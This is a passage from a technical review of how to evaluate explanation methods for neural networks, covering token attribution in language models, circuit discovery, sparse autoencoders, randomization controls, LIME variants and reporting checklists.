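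Such ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction task. If a network mislabels a kit fox but the map neatly outlines the animal, a person may trust the wrong answer more. The trust ratings that Kares and colleagues collected also did not reflect the differences in understanding.

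## Whether the same problems arise in explanations of language models

Both problems recur in explanations of large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Different attribution methods rank the tokens of a prompt differently, and researchers keep extending these methods. Researchers also explain models' internal parts, where several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Developers often defend new methods for doing this with scores that partly random versions of those methods can nearly match.

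### Attributing a long answer to its prompt

A classifier's prediction is a single score, but a language model produces a sequence. Sarpong and Commey list several things one could attribute to features of the input, including the score of one token, the probability of the whole answer, and whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences, whole documents or the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions.

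For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log probability of the answer is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An attribution for the total can hide effects on single tokens. If removing a word from the prompt lowers the first token's term by 2 and raises the second's by 2, occlusion gives the word a score of 0 for the whole answer, although it affected both tokens. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. In the answer "New York", "York" is almost certain after "New" whatever the prompt was, so nearly all of the prompt's attribution comes from the first token.

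*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient times input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and Occlusion on six models, keeping the answer fixed. Every method therefore explains the same output, but the scores do not show whether a different prompt would have led to a different answer.

In *DMDIntel* (2026), four methods ranked different tokens highest for the same sentences. The paper applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients, a method based on principal components and its own new method to two models with three and four billion parameters. For one negative sentence, the new method ranked "trash" and "unable" among the top four tokens on one model, while Integrated Gradients often gave high ranks to words with little bearing on the sentiment. The paper treats this as a weakness of Integrated Gradients. But it appears to judge the rankings against the words a person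 would consider important, and a model may rely on others. It also tests too few sentences to show how often the methods disagree.

Saliency methods extended to language models raise the same questions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient-based methods that explain different targets, such as one token's score, the probabilities of all possible next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. In tests that remove tokens, two of these methods significantly outperformed established gradient-based ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, removing tokens can produce unfamiliar text, just as removing pixels produces unfamiliar pictures.

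*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies errors by attributing the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, the one the model wrongly favoured and an alternative. For instance, if a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the word "Australia" may raise the scores of both "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the subtraction removes whatever it adds to both. Attributions to the prompt's tokens gave no clue to some errors that became clear in an attribution graph, which traces influence through the model's internal states. On a set of mathematics problems, a substantial fraction of errors remained unexplained even with the graph. The paper suggests that numerical errors require analysing single neurons, which is plausible because a heatmap over the text of a problem cannot show that the model carried a digit wrongly.

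### Whether a behaviour has a single circuit

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a network that produces a behaviour. Researchers treat the network as a graph of components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a method called activation patching, researchers run the model on a second sentence with a different correct answer, record a component's activation (its output values), and insert that activation into the run on the first sentence. If the answer shifts, the component matters for the behaviour. The components or connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

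*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a behaviour has only one such explanation, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits each gave every correct answer on their own. Each circuit had, on average, 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its neurons' activations.

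They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms and searching for places in the network where each could be running. For example, a network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ. Both algorithms matched parts of the network perfectly under intervention, in 159 ways altogether.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

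These counts probably overstate the conflict. They include circuits that contain another valid circuit plus some unnecessary connections, and XOR has only four input combinations, far fewer than a language task, so it rules out few candidates. But the two algorithms that passed the intervention test do conflict. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

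They also consider a pragmatic answer, which accepts several explanations as long as each one predicts the behaviour and lets people change it. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to switch a behaviour off, but an engineer who wants to know which steps the network performs would still have to choose between the explanations.

### Whether newer circuit methods improve on older ones

Activation patching is slow because every connection needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

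$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the original sentence, $a'$ is the activation on the second sentence, and $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. This is much like gradient times input, with the second sentence as the reference, and it has the same weakness. One extension therefore uses Integrated Gradients, taking several steps between the two sentences.

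Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared this extension with its parent method. *MIB* stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each method, they kept the highest-scored connections, replaced the rest with activations from the second sentence, and computed how much of the behaviour the circuit $C$ preserved:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

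$N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Each result is the average distance between $F(C)$ and 1 across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. The table shows six of the eleven results; 0 is best.

| Task and model | Random circuit | Attribution patching | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
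| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Questions about colours, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Questions about colours, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Both methods clearly beat the random circuits. Mueller and colleagues correctly conclude that the extension performs best on average, but its lead over the parent is small (0.068 compared with 0.075). Without the first row of the table, the parent would be ahead on average. The extension did better in four of the eleven cases, worse in three and equally well in four. It helped more consistently when the methods scored whole components instead of connections, improving ten of eleven results.

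The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit and tested how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The parent scored 0.73 and the extension 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Another version of the extension that takes the steps separately in each layer scored 0.81, but it did worse than the parent on both sets of science questions with Llama-3.1. So here too, the choice of test can decide whether the extension looks better.

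Exact activation patching did surprisingly badly in some cases. On the Mary and John task with Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49, while attribution patching, which only approximates it, scored 0.15 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They also note that exact patching, like Occlusion, tests each part separately, so it can miss what happens when several parts change together.

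### Whether better autoencoder scores bring practical gains

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of many more units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. For an activation vector $x$, the basic version computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

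and its training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of $x$, and the second pushes most of the latents in $h$ to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. An autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active on any token. Researchers work out what a latent represents from the text that activates it.

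Most extensions aim for better reconstruction with the same number of active latents, but an autoencoder can do well on this measure without explaining anything. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, it could store every activation separately and reconstruct them all perfectly.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. Some of the measures resemble practical tasks. One tests whether setting a few latents to zero stops a classifier from using gender to predict someone's profession. Another tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. A third measures absorption, a fault in which a latent for "starts with S" works on most such words but fails on an arbitrary few, because other latents encode the first letter of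 those words instead.

All six newer designs beat the basic one on absorption, the Paris test and both measures based on removing latents. This is better evidence for extensions than most saliency papers offer. But reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to which extension did best. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns general and specific concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than several of the others but came first on five of the eight measures when the number of active latents was in the usual range.

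The advantage depended on the setting. Matryoshka's lead on the gender task did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. On a test that predicts a concept from a single latent, the basic design gave the best result when it had more active latents than researchers normally allow. Larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against combining the measures into one score.

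### Random controls and simple probes

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the randomization tests used on saliency maps to language models. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model then described each sampled latent and used the description to identify the tokens that activate it. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these identifications. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each token new random input values every time it appeared.

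A network with random weights still passes on information about which token it received. If an activation is a combination of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then a random layer turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that responds only to "dog" and is correctly described as "dog". Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause but don't settle the question. Similarly, a random filter can produce a saliency map that shows edges.

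Still, the result is less damaging than the failure of guided backpropagation, which gave almost the same map for trained and random networks. Here each network had its own autoencoder, and only the average scores matched. The latents themselves differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

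where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed lower. So the test discredits the interpretability score as proof of learning, but it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing learned.

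A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. They fixed either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them, or forced the directions to stay close to a random start. Their headline figures are:

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
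|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps are good evidence that these scores cannot establish that an autoencoder works. But the controls are much stronger than a random ranking of pixels, because each still learns a great deal. An autoencoder with fixed directions learns when to use them. In the version whose directions only had to stay close to their starting values, the cosine similarity to those values could fall to 0.8, so up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length could come from training.

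Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7 to 9 percent. The artificial directions were active independently of each other, so there was no hierarchy of concepts for Matryoshka to capture, which may explain why it did well in *SAEBench* but not here.

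Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different latents depending on their random starting point, as work cited by Korznikov and colleagues shows.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders improve probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a model's activations. On 113 datasets, the researchers compared choosing among five ordinary kinds of probe with choosing among those five plus autoencoder probes. They picked the best probe for each dataset on validation data and then measured its performance on new data. In normal conditions, they picked the autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and adding it to the choice slightly lowered average performance. It brought no average gain when training data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression also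 did better on average than autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

How useful autoencoder latents appear depends on the strength of the method they are compared with. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on single latents clearly beat probes on single neurons, but Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use all the activations. Latents are calculated from those activations and cannot add information, so they could help only by making a concept easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

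### What intervening on internal parts changes

Random controls and simple baselines are as necessary for explanations of language models as for saliency maps. The main difference is that researchers can replace an internal activation with a value the same component takes on another input. This is less artificial than covering part of a photograph with a grey square, although the resulting combination of activations may never occur in normal use.

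Researchers can also state in advance what an intervention should do, whereas they can rarely derive such a definite prediction from an attribution. Suppose someone claims that part of a model's activation records whether to carry a one in addition. The model should carry for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If we copy that part of the activation from the second sum into the run on the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

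Mueller and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare autoencoder latents with plain neurons. Averaged over layers, the latents did worse in all 16 comparisons that included both, though they did slightly better in a few when each method used its best layer. Neither method gave convincing evidence of the carrying step, and in Gemma-2 the results were no better than chance.

Methods that intervene on the model still face the problem of choosing a reference. In the Mary and John task, replacing a name with the other name tests whether the model picks the right person in the sentence, while replacing it with a random name tests whether the model favours a name in the sentence over one that isn't there. The replacement also affects how well a circuit scores. On GPT-2, the circuits found by attribution patching had an error of 0.29 when it inserted average activations and 0.03 when it used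 the second sentence. The final test also used the second sentence as the replacement.

An intervention can also change the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against a method that searches for the directions to replace. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method's explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. Both points can be right, because changing a component can change an answer even if the model did not use that component to produce the original answer.

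## How to test a proposed extension

A claim that an extension is better than its parent method can mean three things. The extension may estimate the same quantity more accurately or with less computation, compute a different quantity that better suits some purpose, or only make the scores easier to read.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A better estimate of the same quantity | LIME with improved sampling | At equal cost, its scores come closer to what the parent gives after a very long run |
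| A different quantity | Integrated Gradients instead of the gradient | A reason why the purpose calls for that quantity, and a test with known answers to that question |
| A clearer display | Blurring a finished map | People use the map more accurately than the parent's map |

A good removal score is not enough on its own to establish any of these claims. It does not measure how close an estimate is to its target, it can be higher for one quantity than another because of how the test alters the input, and the test involves no readers.

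Some changes, such as blurring, are hard to classify. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives a reason to treat blurring as more than a change of display. In a ReLU network, the gradient times input scores of all the pixels add up to the output, apart from the biases. A blurred score is a weighted average of the scores around a pixel, so it roughly summarises what that small region contributed. Knowing this is often more useful than knowing the contribution of one pixel.

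### More stable versions of LIME

LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists this among its limitations. An extension that reduces this variation without changing the quantity LIME estimates would give a better estimate.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered copies per run. LIME selected five features each time, but only three of them appeared consistently. Their extension selects features one at a time and tests whether the leading candidate is significantly ahead of the runner-up. If it is not, S-LIME increases the number of copies from $n$ to

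$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $p$ is the p-value of the comparison, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 0.2$, for example, 1,000 copies become about 3,800.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Averaged over 50 test cases with 20 runs each, the index for the top five features was 0.80 for LIME and 0.84 for S-LIME on the breast cancer data, and 0.34 for LIME and 0.99 for S-LIME on hospital records used to predict sepsis. But LIME always had 1,000 copies, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the first dataset and 100,000 on the second. They acknowledge that more copies would stabilise LIME too, and that the difficulty is knowing how many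 to use. Their results are good evidence that S-LIME solves that problem, but they don't show that it is more stable than LIME when both use the same number of copies.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) made the comparison at equal numbers of copies. It traces the instability to LIME's weights. A copy with $k$ missing regions has the weight $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. At the default width for images, 0.25, a copy that lacks a single region has a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. Almost every copy then has negligible weight, and LIME's penalty on large scores pulls all the scores towards zero. The paper's extension, GLIME-Binomial, draws copies near the original more often and weights all copies equally. The paper proves that GLIME-Binomial gives the same scores as LIME when the number of copies is unlimited.

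"GLIME: General, Stable and Local LIME Explanation" tested explanations of 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each. At the default kernel width, LIME's top 20 regions had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across seeds, even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies of each photograph. For comparison, two random sets of 20 regions would score about 0.33 if the photograph had 40 regions. GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 copies.

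Stable scores can still be wrong, though. If $a$ is the attribution from unlimited copies and $\hat{a}$ is the estimate from one run, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{a} - a\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[\hat{a}] - a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat{a} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{a}]\|^2$$

Repeated runs measure only the last term, which is zero for any method that always returns the same scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation between runs, which has the same limitation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures how well the fitted model predicts the original model's outputs near the input, and a method cannot do well on that measure just by returning the same scores every time.

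This limitation may affect the GLIME result. By the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial at the default width removes each region with a probability of about one in nine million. In 400 copies of a photograph with 40 regions, the chance that it removes any region is about 0.2 percent. A fit to 400 intact copies would give every region the same score on every run, so the scores would not distinguish the regions. The experiments may have scaled the width differently. The results at larger widths are more convincing. At a width of 1, GLIME-Binomial removes each region about 27 percent of the time, and it still needed fewer copies than LIME for similar stability. Tan and colleagues also found that the two methods' scores converged as the number of copies grew, which supports the claim that both methods estimate the same quantity.

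The same paper presents GLIME-Gauss, which, much like C-LIME, adds noise to the photograph instead of removing regions. It computes something different from LIME, so its stability does not make it a better estimate of LIME's scores. Its users need a reason to measure the effect of noise.

### The steps

1. **State the quantity.** Write down what the extension estimates and whether the parent estimates the same thing, because otherwise nobody can tell a corrected error from a changed question. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts LIME's many variants by the step they alter, which helps here. Drawing more copies leaves LIME's target unchanged, while replacing its linear model with a decision tree does not. A claim of greater accuracy fails if the two methods settle on different scores as their budgets grow.

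2. **Match the cost and the tuning.** Give the parent as many runs of the model and as many trial settings as the extension, and tune both on separate data, because a larger budget alone can improve a score. For independent samples, the random error typically shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten times as many samples cut it by a factor of about three. On the hand-built AND network of Lee and colleagues, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.355 and sampled Shapley values had 0.010, although both estimate Shapley values. But the sampled version took about ten times as long as other methods in their language-model test. If the parent catches up once it has the same budget, the new idea did not produce the gain.

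3. **Include control explanations.** Score a random ranking and an edge detector on every test, because a number means little until one knows what a map that ignores the model would get. The extension has a serious problem if either control matches it. If the extension also smooths or rescales its map, apply the same processing to the controls.

4. **Remove one ingredient at a time.** Extensions often combine several changes, and only one of them may matter. Tan and colleagues ran LIME without its weights and then without its penalty. At small kernel widths, dropping the weights made LIME more stable, while dropping the penalty helped only a little. An ingredient can also be easy to overlook. Rao and colleagues found that the gaps between methods narrowed considerably when they computed every map at the same layer of the network, so part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the layer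 people usually apply it to. If the score stays the same without the ingredient that the paper presents as new, the paper's explanation of the gain is wrong.

5. **Run randomization and ground-truth tests.** These can expose a map that does not depend on the model, or one that credits features with no effect. An extension fails if its maps stay the same when someone scrambles the last layers, or if it highlights regions that cannot influence the output. Passing is only a minimum, and a larger change after scrambling is not a better pass. A hand-built network is also a cheap way to catch mistakes in the software.

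6. **Choose several removal tests in advance.** Use different replacement values, with and without retraining, on several models and datasets, because the ranking of methods can change with each of these. Choosing in advance matters because trying many tests makes a lucky result likely. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, an extension that brings no improvement still has a 40 percent chance of at least one apparent success. Repeat the runs as well. On trained networks where one feature sets the weight of another, Lee and colleagues report an average error of 0.084 for Integrated Gradients and 0.124 for gradient times input, but the standard deviations across five networks were 0.070 and 0.113. Comparing the two methods within each network would show whether the difference is consistent. A gain that reverses between tests, or that is no larger than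 the variation between runs, does not support a general claim.

7. **Test with people if the claim is about understanding.** Better removal scores do not reliably make maps more useful. Show separate groups the extension, the parent, a control map or no map, and have them predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The claim fails if people with the extension do no better than people with the parent. Ratings are weaker evidence, including those that Tan and colleagues collected. Ten people rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own intuition, with averages of 3.37 out of 5 for GLIME and 2.96 for LIME.

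### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers extend a saliency method by averaging its results over 50 noisy copies of each photograph. To test the extension, they remove the half of the pixels that each method ranks highest and retrain the network, which had 80 percent accuracy on intact photographs. Accuracy falls to 70 percent with the original method's ranking and 62 percent with the extension's. Lower accuracy is better in this test, so they report an improvement of eight percentage points.

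A second team repeats the test and adds blurred maps. They choose the blur that makes neighbouring pixels' scores as similar in the parent's map as in the extension's, then apply the same blur to the other maps. They retrain the model five times for each map.

| Map | Passes through the network per photograph | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 74.0% |
| Random, blurred | 0 | 71.0% |
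| Parent | 1 | 70.0% |
| Parent, blurred | 1 | 61.5% |
| Extension | 50 | 62.0% |
| Extension, blurred | 50 | 61.4% |

The blurred parent does half a point better than the extension. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4, so the two are effectively tied. Averaging over noisy copies therefore brought no measurable gain beyond blurring, and it took 50 times the computation. Blurring also improved the random map by three points. That map doesn't depend on the network, so smoothness alone can improve results on this test.

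This result would remove the paper's only reason for preferring the extension, though it would not show that the extension is unfaithful or that its maps are the same as the blurred parent's. If the blurred extension had reached 57 percent instead, averaging would have contributed something that blurring could not, and the next step would be to check whether that gain also appeared in other tests.

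### The reporting checklist and saliency cards

Many papers leave out the details needed to follow these steps. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using attributions should report. The first three specify the question, the next four the method and the last three the evidence.

| Item to report | What it would reveal about an extension |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Whether the extension and its parent explain the same output |
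| Features and display | Whether blurring, clipping or absolute values made the map cleaner |
| Reference input | Whether a new reference could account for the gain |
| Meaning of an absent feature, or how the method alters the input | Whether the extension estimates the parent's quantity |
| Path or sampling scheme | How many steps or samples the method used |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Which of the parent's guarantees the extension gives up |
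| Approximation error and random seeds | Whether the gain is larger than the random variation |
| Randomization tests | Whether the map depends on the model |
| At least one faithfulness measure and one stability measure | Whether better stability came at the expense of faithfulness |
| Known failures | Whether the parent's defects remain |

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers how a method was used, not whether it beats another, so authors could complete every item without testing the parent method or a random map. One of the two completed examples describes Integrated Gradients with a blurred reference. It reports an integration error below 1 percent for 200 steps, compared with 2,000, which shows that the estimate is accurate. But its insertion score of 0.74 is hard to interpret without a control's score. The checklist also accepts a single faithfulness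 measure, so authors can still pick the most favourable one.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard summary for each method, based on a review of 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations. A card covers ten attributes in three groups:

- **Methodology:** whether repeated runs give the same map, how much depends on the user's settings, whether the method needs access to the model's internals, how much computation it takes, and how easy it is to explain what the scores mean.
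- **Sensitivity:** whether the map responds appropriately to changes in the input, the class being explained and the model.
- **Perceptibility:** whether the map highlights few unnecessary features, and whether what people see in it matches the scores.

Comparing an extension's card with its parent's would show the drawbacks that come with the improvement. SmoothGrad usually makes gradient maps less cluttered, but it also adds randomness, two settings for the user to choose and many more passes through the network. Listing each kind of sensitivity separately is also useful, since a method can respond to the input and still give nearly the same map for every class. The main weakness of a card is that it mostly collects existing results, and a new extension may have none except those in the paper that proposed it.

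Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about the cards. The eight who had used saliency methods had mostly chosen them because they were popular. With the cards, they chose based on what their work required, and their requirements conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlight few features, because colleagues had to inspect long protein sequences by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant feature to avoid missing a spurious one. An extension that makes maps sparser would therefore help the biologist but hinder the developer, even if it passed every test.
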